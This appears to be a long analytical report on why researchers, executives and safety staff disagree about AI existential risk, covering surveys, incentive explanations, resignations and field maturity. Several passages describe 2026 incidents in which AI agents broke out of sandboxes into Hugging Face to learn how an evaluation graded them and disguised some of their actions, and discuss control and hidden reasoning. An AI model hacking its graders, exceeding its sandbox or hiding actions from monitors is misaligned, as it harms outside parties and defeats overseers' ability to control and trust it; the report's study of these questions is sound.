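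The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each estimate changed by a fifth of its original value, but the concerned group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics', and many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

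People who take part in adversarial collaborations seldom give up their position. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34 per cent said their beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they hadn't and 41 per cent said it was complicated. The lack of agreement on AI is therefore not a sign of unusual stubbornness.

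Lack of familiarity probably explains some of the indifference of researchers who have never looked into the subject, but it can't explain why participants who spent weeks studying it still gave estimates of the risk that differed by a factor of more than 150. Those participants were mostly forecasters and risk specialists, not ordinary machine learning researchers, but famous machine learning researchers are divided too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Forlini (2026) writes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned.

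The institute traced much of the disagreement to four beliefs about the future:

- How long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.
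- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- Whether killing every human being would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI.
- How well society will respond to the dangers.

The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI, such as a collapse in population or well-being, at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Most of these sceptics evidently thought that AI could do severe harm, but that people would have centuries to prevent it.

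The institute also looked for questions whose answers would change the participants' minds before 2030. One of the best was whether METR, the evaluator that later investigated OpenAI, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments, but said they would respond to real-world demonstrations. The break-in at Hugging Face didn't show agents surviving an attempt to shut them down, but it was close enough to what the sceptics had in mind that the institute should ask the same 22 people again.

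### LeCun on the limits of current methods

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong kind of machine to fear. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that these models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in a sequence, were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). His company is developing "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world works and anticipate what will happen in it. Many others share his doubts about language models, since only 27 per cent of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI.

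People who are concerned can accept all of this. If LeCun's new method works, it may lead to the systems they fear, so his argument affects when the danger will come more than whether it will. A system also does not need human-like intelligence to do great harm. According to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October that, outside mathematics and software development, AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. Those are large exceptions, because an agent needs software skills to break into computers, and both mathematics and software skills are useful for building better AI.

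In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives a more detailed argument against runaway improvement. He discusses OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem about the motion of fluids, and the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts it released in October. He accepts that many such results are correct, but says that improving parts of an AI system under human direction is very different from a process that keeps improving itself. Biologists can make many of a cell's components, but they can't assemble a living cell from simple chemicals because the parts have to sustain each other. He adds that an optimiser works towards an objective someone supplies, and nobody knows what objective would lead it to discover calculus.

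The analogy is a useful warning against counting components as progress towards the whole. But it starts from simple chemicals, whereas AI developers already have working systems and can hand over the work of improving them to machines one task at a time. If people still supplied the occasional new idea while machines did the rest, progress could be dangerously fast without being fully self-sustaining.

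In *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that humans owe this desire to evolution. The standard reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent with no such desire might still seek power because power helps with its task. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, which few would attribute to ambition.

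LeCun is unimpressed by that example. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He has "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he considers totally preventable. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, takes much the same view in Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He blames bad engineering practice and says chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. (They do set off test explosions, but at sites where nobody else will get hurt, which is roughly what OpenAI thought it was doing.)

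LeCun's first point is close to Russell's warning about AI that does exactly what people ask for. The two sides mainly disagree about whether good engineering will keep such systems contained. The Three Mile Island and Challenger accidents were also preventable, and LeCun himself says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Aviation's standards are backed by independent investigators and by regulators who can ground a fleet, but AI companies have no equivalent yet.

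The events of 2026 haven't changed LeCun's or Jordan's mind. Jordan still calls superintelligence a science-fiction term. He says Hinton expects people to copy the brain in silicon, make many copies, and combine what the copies learn until intelligence grows exponentially. Jordan says no step of this is credible. But making many copies of a model is already routine, since OpenAI's roughly 1,200 agents ran on two models. It is reasonable to doubt that combining what copies learn leads to exponential growth.

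It is hard to say what incident would count against someone who attributes every incident to bad design. One possible test is an escape from a sandbox that outside security experts had approved. LeCun will look right if several years pass without such an escape while agents become much more capable.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal, rather than treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that the changes will take decades because so many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and its effects on the world. But he called existential threats a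 valid thing to worry about and was glad that people were researching them.

People concerned about catastrophic risk reply that economic bottlenecks don't slow down an agent that escapes during testing. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a system that could break into the hospital's computers today. The 2026 incidents all happened before the systems involved had gone through any of those bottlenecks.

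Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, largely accept this. Writing on 14 September, they say they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking, because they underplayed how uneven its abilities are. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and call for urgent investment in controlling those agents.

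They still think the incidents were mainly a security problem. They believe known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and they expect more benefit from further work on control than on alignment. They also reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and prefer to build defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Many safety researchers expect control to get harder as agents learn to hide their reasoning.

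Kapoor and Narayanan also claim that the agents' behaviour supports their continuity hypothesis, because it became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. If warnings always come that early, society can correct its mistakes as it goes. LeCun made a similar point in Seoul when he said that AI improves gradually in different areas, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over.

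The incidents fit this hypothesis, but they include only the agents that were caught. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Early warnings also help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI let its tests continue after the alerts in June. Researchers could test the hypothesis by recording how long each incident goes unnoticed. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, companies should keep finding incidents while the damage is small. If safety researchers are right about hidden reasoning, incidents should go unnoticed for longer as models improve, unless monitoring improves faster.

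### Present harms

Some researchers object that talk of extinction takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. In 2026, for example, Kroll and colleagues rejected questions about existential risk as a distraction. One of Field's respondents wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Several of the researchers Gates interviewed were more worried about misuse than about AI with the wrong goals. Only 3 per cent of respondents to the open question published in March 2026 named existential risk as their greatest worry.

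A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine draws attention away from the real issues and benefits technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Big bang, low bar* replied in 2024 that the bar for taking a danger seriously should be very low when so much is at stake, and that warnings from leading scientists such as Russell easily clear it. *Nature* had no comparable expertise behind its confident dismissal. The reply is convincing against the dismissal, but it doesn't settle priorities, because many remote dangers would clear a very low bar and nobody can work on all of them.

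Researchers could also test the claim that concern about extinction distracts from other harms of AI. If it does, we would expect newspapers to publish fewer articles about biased software and wrongful accusations when extinction is in the news, and funders to give less to work on these problems. Concern about one danger might instead make people take the others more seriously.

The incidents of 2026 don't refute the argument for putting present harms first, since they killed nobody and the Dutch benefits scandal did far more damage to individual lives. But they make it harder to treat loss of control as purely hypothetical, because Hugging Face was a real victim. An individual researcher still has to choose between the two problems, since time spent on sandboxes can't be spent on benefits software. A government has less need to choose, because a law that required companies to report serious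 failures and let outsiders investigate them could cover both problems.

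## Employers, careers and incentives

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, sees a "0% chance" that AI will end the world, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments restricted AI, and Hubinger has his job because Anthropic takes the danger seriously. Critics can therefore attribute either man's opinion to his job without discussing AI itself.

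### Four explanations and their predictions

Opinions can go with employers for several reasons, and none of them requires anyone to lie.

| Explanation | Why employer and opinion would go together | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Playing down | People who earn money and standing by building AI have a reason to think, or at least say, that it is safe | They become less concerned after taking the job, and speak more freely in anonymous surveys or after leaving |
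| Hype | A company gains if investors and customers think its product is extraordinarily powerful | Its leaders sound more alarmed in public than in private, warn most around launches and share sales, and propose remedies that cost the company little |
| Selection | People who already worry about AI choose safety jobs | They were just as worried before they joined, and the job hardly changes their opinions |
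| Inside evidence | Staff see unreleased models and test results | They become more concerned once they have access, colleagues with the same access come to agree, and outsiders follow when the results come out |

More than one of these explanations can be true, so the most obvious test, comparing the average answers of company staff and professors, is unreliable. If pay leads company staff to play the danger down while publicity leads them to play it up, their average might look just like the professors'. Most of the predictions concern change over time, so the best study would ask people for their estimates before they start a job and every year afterwards, with a promise that their employer will never see the answers.

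### How much selection can do

Recruitment can make high concern about catastrophic risk more common on safety teams than in the wider field, even if employers change no one's mind. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 are highly concerned, and safety teams recruit 5 per cent of the concerned researchers and 1 per cent of the rest. The teams would have 50 highly concerned members and 90 others, so about 36 per cent of their members would be highly concerned, compared with 10 per cent of the field.

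In general, if a share *c* of the field is concerned and concerned people are *k* times as likely to join, the concerned share of the team is

*ck* / (*ck* + 1 − *c*)

The odds that a researcher in the field is concerned are one to nine. Selection multiplies those odds by *k*, the number of times likelier concerned people are to join a safety team, so with *k* = 5 the team's odds are five to nine. If 80 per cent of a safety team were highly concerned, its odds would be four to one, or 36 times the field's. If concerned people were only five times as likely to join, something else, such as inside evidence or pressure from colleagues, would have to explain the rest of the difference.

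Self-selection also occurs when people leave. If 10 of the 50 concerned members quit in protest, the team's concerned share drops from 36 to 31 per cent. Someone who surveyed the team before and after might wrongly conclude that the work had reassured people.

### Comparisons between groups

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the median estimate of catastrophic risk was at least 5 per cent among both university and industry respondents. This is slight evidence against the idea that industry researchers play down the risk, though the survey's "industry" group is much broader than the companies where the incentive to do so would be greatest.

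In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, but agreed less that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. If their jobs had taught them to dismiss the danger, one would expect them to agree more with all three statements. However, the averages suggest that only 14 people from industry rated the statements, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

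Safety specialists give higher numbers than ordinary researchers, as every explanation except playing down would lead one to expect. Two small surveys asked such specialists for probabilities shortly before the 2022 ESPAI:

| Respondents | Answers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in AI safety and governance, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | 10% | 23% |
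| Researchers on long-term AI questions, 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2022 | 559 | An extremely bad long-run effect of machines that can do every task | 5% | 14% |

The 2020 specialists and the conference authors differed surprisingly little. At least half of the specialists gave 10 per cent or more, as did 48 per cent of the authors. The specialists' question was also broader, because it included futures in which humanity survives but achieves far less than it could have.

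The 2020 specialist survey's results were closer to the authors' answers than to the results of the 2021 specialist survey. The 2021 median was three times as high as the 2020 one, even though the 2021 survey left out misuse. One reason may be that 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in 2021 worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, compared with 1 of 43 in 2020. The man who ran the 2021 survey also worked there. The format may have mattered too, because respondents in 2020 chose from a list with fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which could have made low answers seem normal.

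In the 2021 survey, specialists' estimates of the risk also differed widely by employer, with a median of 70 per cent at MIRI and 26 per cent at OpenAI. The gap could arise because OpenAI's respondents played down the risk, or because few people who think the risk is small would apply to MIRI. Hype can't explain it, because OpenAI's respondents, who had a product to sell, were much less alarmed. Only five respondents were from MIRI, too few to support a firmer conclusion.

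### Warnings as advertising

Many people see AI executives' warnings about catastrophic risk as sales talk. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* lists three suspected motives: marketing the products, presenting the company as the best steward of a dangerous technology, and encouraging regulation that suits the industry's leaders. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

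Jones (2026) wrote *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* for a campaign called Pull the Plug. He uses "criti-hype" to mean exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology, and he complains, fairly, that journalists repeat the percentages without asking for evidence. He also recalls that Bill Gates promised in 2004 to eliminate spam within two years, and that Elon Musk once expected a man on Mars within ten. But those were promises, and people who exaggerate a product's benefits to sell it have no obvious reason to exaggerate the chance that it will kill their customers.

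Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. Both companies released new models that same month, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says that Anthropic plans to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list many remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning proves little about whether Anthropic believes it.

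The remedies that executives support also partly fit the view that their warnings are hype. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* points out that Altman and Musk, who both supported Amodei's call, had just attended a meeting at which the American government urged other countries to regulate AI lightly. Executives might support limits on everyone in principle but avoid particular laws in practice if their warnings were hype, but they might also do so if they sincerely feared AI and disliked being regulated.

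Some founders of AI companies were worried about the technology before they had anything to sell, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss as hype. Musk was warning about extinction long before he had an AI company of his own, and Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, five years before he helped to found Anthropic. The companies may well have learned since then that fear attracts attention. But Huang also profits from AI and does not promote it with talk of extinction, which suggests that such talk is not reliably good for business.

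### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Australian Computer Society (ACS) later counted over 1,250 signatories, including researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks", and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to do so. They wanted a way to slow AI down but did not say when it should be used. The letter was therefore more cautious than ACS suggests when it describes the signatories as begging the US government to slow AI down.

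If pay and status reliably kept people quiet, few would have signed a letter like this. But signing was fairly safe, because a thousand colleagues were doing the same, some bosses had signed too, and nobody's employer would have to slow down unless its competitors did. A letter asking the signatories' own company to stop something, even if its competitors didn't, would be a better test of whether employees play down risks.

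Some of the supporting statements sound like advertising. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI spoke of AI "performing superhuman feats of software engineering" and making mathematical breakthroughs. But the letter weakens the theory that only safety teams are worried. Shengjia Zhao, whose job as chief scientist of Meta's AI division is to build the models, warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks" if the pace of progress is left unmanaged.

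The quoted statements rely only on public information about the mathematics and the break-in. The 1,250 signatures don't show how common the opinion is, because we don't know how many employees saw the letter and decided not to sign.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". In posts viewed more than 100 million times, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could "kill us all" this decade. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

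If Coxon is right about the private conversations, they are good evidence against the hype explanation, which predicts the opposite. They are consistent with people playing down the risk, at least in what they say aloud. But Coxon alone chose which conversations to mention, and he had just quit his job over the issue, so he may have remembered the frightened colleagues better than the calm ones.

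He also told the BBC that some employees are so worried about instability that they are thinking of buying land, according to *Работещите в сферата на ИИ са "искрено уплашени" за бъдещето на човечеството*, Dnes.bg's Bulgarian account of the interview. People who were only pretending to be afraid would not plan to spend their own money this way. Land would not protect them from extinction, though, so this suggests that they fear an upheaval that some people would survive.

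Coxon did pretraining research (the first and largest stage of building a model) at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and RadarOnline's *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (2026) quotes his comparison of the two. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but race to get there first because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. Both companies offer their staff a great deal of money if AI succeeds, so pay alone can't explain the difference he noticed. Selection can, because people who worry about AI have a reason to prefer the company with the more cautious reputation. The influence of colleagues after they join can also explain it.

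The belief that one's own company must win because the others are worse also deserves suspicion, since it lets someone frightened by AI keep a well-paid job with a clear conscience. Pay might change what people conclude from their estimate of the danger without changing the estimate itself. A survey of probability estimates alone would not detect this.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of AI hype, rejects Coxon's forecast but thinks that his three years at the two companies put him in a position to report what people there commonly think. Coxon could report his colleagues' opinions accurately even if those opinions are wrong. Marcus also defended Coxon against false claims about his career, including that he was an entry-level employee.

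### Colleagues who agreed

Several people backed Coxon within days. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, agreed and added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

If Marks is right, this counts against the playing-down explanation, because senior employees usually own more shares and have more status to lose. It fits the inside-evidence explanation, since they also see more, but it fits selection equally well. Anthropic's first employees, who are now senior, joined a small company whose founders were already worried about AI, while later ones joined a famous and fast-growing business. One way to separate these two explanations would be to look only at senior people who joined recently. If they are as concerned as the early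 employees, and were less concerned when they arrived, inside evidence is the better explanation. Among the conference authors in the ESPAI, seniority made little difference.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that week, said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This was a change of mind, which selection does not predict. However, he was hardly a sceptic before, since he had co-written the 2016 safety paper with Amodei (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). He also did not need inside evidence to become more worried. AI had made enormous progress within a year in acting autonomously, hacking and speeding up AI research (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026), and much of this was public.

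METR reviewed Anthropic's internal risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. This is a partial test of whether employees have alarming evidence that outsiders lack, and the reviewers evidently found nothing terrifying about those models. The result doesn't contradict Hubinger or Coxon, who mainly fear systems that don't exist yet. But the staff of a frontier company have less of an advantage over everyone else in judging future systems.

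Others have given similar reasons for resigning. By June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had counted at least ten people who had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, and argued that ten were harder to dismiss than one or two. A week after Coxon, the safety researcher Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind, warning that AI might kill everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post* (2026).

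Employees who resigned publicly to warn about the risks gave up something to do so, so it is hard to believe they were advertising for their former employers. But we can't infer what the average employee thinks from these resignations, because only employees who are worried resign publicly over the risks.

### The interviews at frominside.ai

In late September, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published video interviews at frominside.ai with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one in two. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who still works at OpenAI, said the companies are racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

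Palisade is open about how it chose the interviewees. According to the Czech site SMARTmania, it approached them through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews. The only person from Anthropic in the series is Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade. The interviews are therefore more useful for understanding these opinions than for estimating how common they are, which they can't show.

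The interviews give some support to the idea that career incentives lead researchers to play down risks. Interviewees said that AI companies celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI in 2024, had found the company increasingly divided into separate groups and harder to influence. Still, several interviewees criticised their current employer on camera, under their own names.

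Two interviewees directly addressed their own motives. Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger. He may be right about his work, but this belief is convenient for a safety researcher at an AI company, just as Huang's figure of 0 per cent is convenient for Huang.

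Irving, who no longer works for either company, was the most critical. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much the race is purely a coordination problem, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Former employees risk less by saying such things than current employees do. One former employee's comments can't show whether current employees privately agree with him, but a survey that asked both groups the same question could.

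### Staff who laughed

The BBC found people with similar careers who thought the warnings were ridiculous. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian retelling of the BBC's report, says the BBC spoke to several people who had worked for companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Some answered "Lol" or "Haaaaaa". They objected that predictions of extinction rest on very hypothetical scenarios and lack concrete evidence. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new alarm was exaggerated for the same reason.

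Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10 per cent but did not call it inevitable, so the two statements are compatible.

Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, explained the laughter differently. He said that people in the industry had been discussing for years the idea that AI was going to kill everyone, and that some laughed because it was old news, not because they thought it was false. Jain had founded an AI safety research company that summer, and he pointed to practical dangers such as hackers getting around a model's safeguards.

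The account fits poorly with the idea that insiders have seen evidence of danger. If working at these companies revealed something alarming, most people who had worked there should be alarmed. This objection has some force, but a data scientist at Meta may never see the most capable models, and people who left a year or more ago have missed the systems that changed Christiano's mind. Playing down the risk doesn't explain the sceptics' views particularly well either, since some had already left and were free to say anything, although former employees often keep their shares. The sceptics may simply have considered the arguments and found them weak, like many of the researchers whom Gates interviewed in 2022.

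Neither frominside.ai nor the BBC's report shows how common these opinions are, because Palisade looked for worried people and the BBC looked for sceptical ones.

### Money and friends in AI safety

AI safety has incentives similar to those that critics point to in AI companies. Researchers in the field can win grants, jobs and respect by being concerned about the danger. A researcher who came to think the danger was small might have to find a new subject and would probably disagree with most of her friends.

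Some of this money also funds research on attitudes to catastrophic risk. Open Philanthropy funded the eight-week adversarial collaboration and helped to fund the National Academies' report, a Cambridge safety fellowship paid for Field's survey, and some of Katja Grace's funders have supported campaigns about existential risk. As a result, people who are already worried choose many of the survey questions. This doesn't make the results wrong, and several were inconvenient for the funders. The adversarial collaboration, for example, hardly changed the sceptics' views.

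Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examine the AI safety community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that the community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge strengthen each other. A student might read a forum, get career advice from a charity such as 80,000 Hours, win a prize for an essay on AI risk and then take a job with people who did the same. At each stage she meets more people who share her opinion, and it becomes harder to tell how much of her confidence comes from evidence and how much from being around people who agree with her.

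That account of how such a community could keep its members concerned is plausible, but it does not show whether they become more concerned than the evidence warrants. Selection would produce a similar community even if members did not influence one another. In the 2020 survey of specialists, 69 per cent of respondents said they had become less confident in the community's best-known scenario, in which a single superintelligent system takes over, since they first got involved. Some may only have moved their worry to other scenarios, but the shift is still a small piece of evidence against strong conformity, because people who punish dissent do not usually lose confidence in their best-known scenario in such numbers.

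Social pressure can also lead people to give lower estimates of risk, the opposite of what critics suspect. A respondent to the 2020 survey later described feeling uneasy about giving a probability of about 65 per cent when respected colleagues would probably say 10. The respondent had also noticed unintentionally giving lower numbers to people who might find high ones off-putting. Coxon said much the same about executives and the press. If this is common, published estimates from worried people are too low, and anonymous ones should be higher.

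A fair test of whether money affects researchers' concern about catastrophic risk would compare their views before and after they receive a safety grant, and before and after they receive shares in an AI company. If money matters, those who receive grants should become more concerned and those who receive shares less. Applicants who narrowly missed the same grants would make a good comparison group, because they started with similar opinions and didn't get the money.

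### Motives and arguments

AI companies' warnings about extinction could be true even if critics are right that the companies issue them to make their products sound powerful. Rejecting a claim because of where it comes from is known as the genetic fallacy. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) hold both that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have selfish reasons for wanting to slow AI down and that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

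Motives do matter when a listener has to take someone's word for something. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and then hears a company warn that it is. If the company had nothing to gain, it might issue such a warning with a probability of 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. The listener's estimate should then rise to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 per cent

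If the company wants the publicity, it might warn with a probability of 0.7 even when there is no danger. Replacing 0.2 with 0.7 puts the listener's probability of danger at about 11 per cent, so once she knows the motive, the warning should barely change her original estimate of 10 per cent. Her estimate should fall below 10 per cent only if the company is more likely to warn when its product is safe than when it is dangerous. Similarly, if Huang would deny the danger whether or not it existed, his denial is very weak evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real.

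Listeners can check an argument for themselves, unlike testimony. An agent that someone has switched off cannot finish its task, and this is true whether the person who points it out works for Anthropic, Nvidia or a charity. Researchers need experiments to find out whether real AI systems will reason this way, and whether people can stop them if they do. A speaker's motive matters when outsiders cannot check the evidence, as with Coxon's private conversations or the material that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

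Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher who puts the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, accuses part of the industry of behaving like tobacco and oil companies. He told a conference in October that "Big tobacco lied about lung cancer" and that part of "big AI" now says the risks are fake, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026). The comparison fits Huang better than Amodei, who has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". But the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from studies comparing smokers with non-smokers, not from tobacco companies' profits, and the companies' own files later showed how much their executives had known.

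## Field maturity and standards of evidence

Epidemiologists could show that smoking kills because a great many smokers had already died. Nobody can do a similar study of AI systems that escape human control, since no known escape has killed anyone. The lack of accidents may explain much of the difference in safety culture between machine learning and nuclear power. On this view, the difference exists because machine learning hasn't had the experiences that made nuclear engineers careful, not because AI researchers are badly informed or corrupt.

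### A young field

Without accidents to investigate, nobody works out a theory of how the systems fail. Without such a theory, a professional body has nothing definite to examine candidates on, so it can't sensibly license them. Courts and employers can't say what a competent practitioner should have foreseen, so practitioners have no shared duty of care. Students therefore learn to build models without learning how models cause harm. The few people who worry about harm become specialists with their own workshops and job titles, and everyone else leaves safety to them.

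Stuart Russell often points out that civil engineers treat staying up as part of what they mean by a bridge, not as a separate subject. He thinks AI researchers should likewise treat doing what people want as part of what they mean by a good AI system.

Bridge builders took a long time to adopt safety standards. The Tay Bridge in Scotland blew down in a storm in December 1879, killing everyone on the train crossing it. Its designer told the inquiry that he had made no special allowance for wind. Officials then set a wind pressure that railway bridges had to withstand. Licensing also tended to follow disasters. Texas began to license engineers in 1937, the year a gas explosion killed about 300 people at a school there. Russell's comparison therefore supports the maturity explanation, but it is a little unfair as a criticism of AI researchers, who haven't had a comparable disaster.

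Machine learning dates back to at least 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, an early learning machine. By comparison, the United States began to license pilots in 1927, only 24 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Machine learning is young only in the sense that its products have recently become able to do serious harm, which is roughly true of AI agents but not of driverless cars or medical software. If the field's youth explains its safety habits, people who work on cars and medical software should already have better habits than people who work on general models. The National Academies committee studied that kind of application and still found very little contact between machine learning researchers and safety engineers, so accidents change habits slowly at best.

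### The alchemy dispute

Researchers have argued publicly about machine learning's lack of theory. In December 2017, Ben Recht and Google's Ali Rahimi won an award for an old paper at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). In his acceptance speech, Rahimi told colleagues that "Machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that they had many tricks that worked but few explanations of why.

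Rahimi and Recht clarified their position a few days later in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They used "rigour" to mean better experiments more than mathematical theory. They complained that the field had come to equate empirical work with "beating benchmarks", and they wanted simple controlled experiments like those physicists do. They weren't asking researchers to invent less or slow down.

One of their own examples shows how hard it can be to tell why a model fails. A small change in how a program rounded numbers had ruined the training of a model, and the speech presented this as a sign of how fragile the methods were. The model used Adam, a popular training algorithm that keeps a running average *v* of the squared gradient *g*, which measures how the error changes as the model's numbers change:

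new *v* = *βv* + (1 − *β*)*g*²

Developers had set *β* to 0.999. The program rounded this to 1, so new gradients had no effect on *v*, which stayed at its starting value of zero, and the algorithm divided by zero. A colleague found this cause after the speech. Rahimi and Recht accepted that it was an ordinary software bug, and less serious than cases in which adding the same numbers in a different order made training produce a very different result.

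LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought that demanding theory was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years when nobody could prove that training them would succeed, although they worked well in practice. He compared using only methods that come with a theory to looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them elsewhere.

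LeCun's history is largely right, but the steam engine example weakens the case for being relaxed about safety. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century. After decades of them, American law required pressure tests for steamboat boilers from 1852, while physicists were still working out the laws of thermodynamics. Safety rules can therefore come before a full theory, so a field that lacks a theory has less excuse for not having such rules than the maturity explanation suggests.

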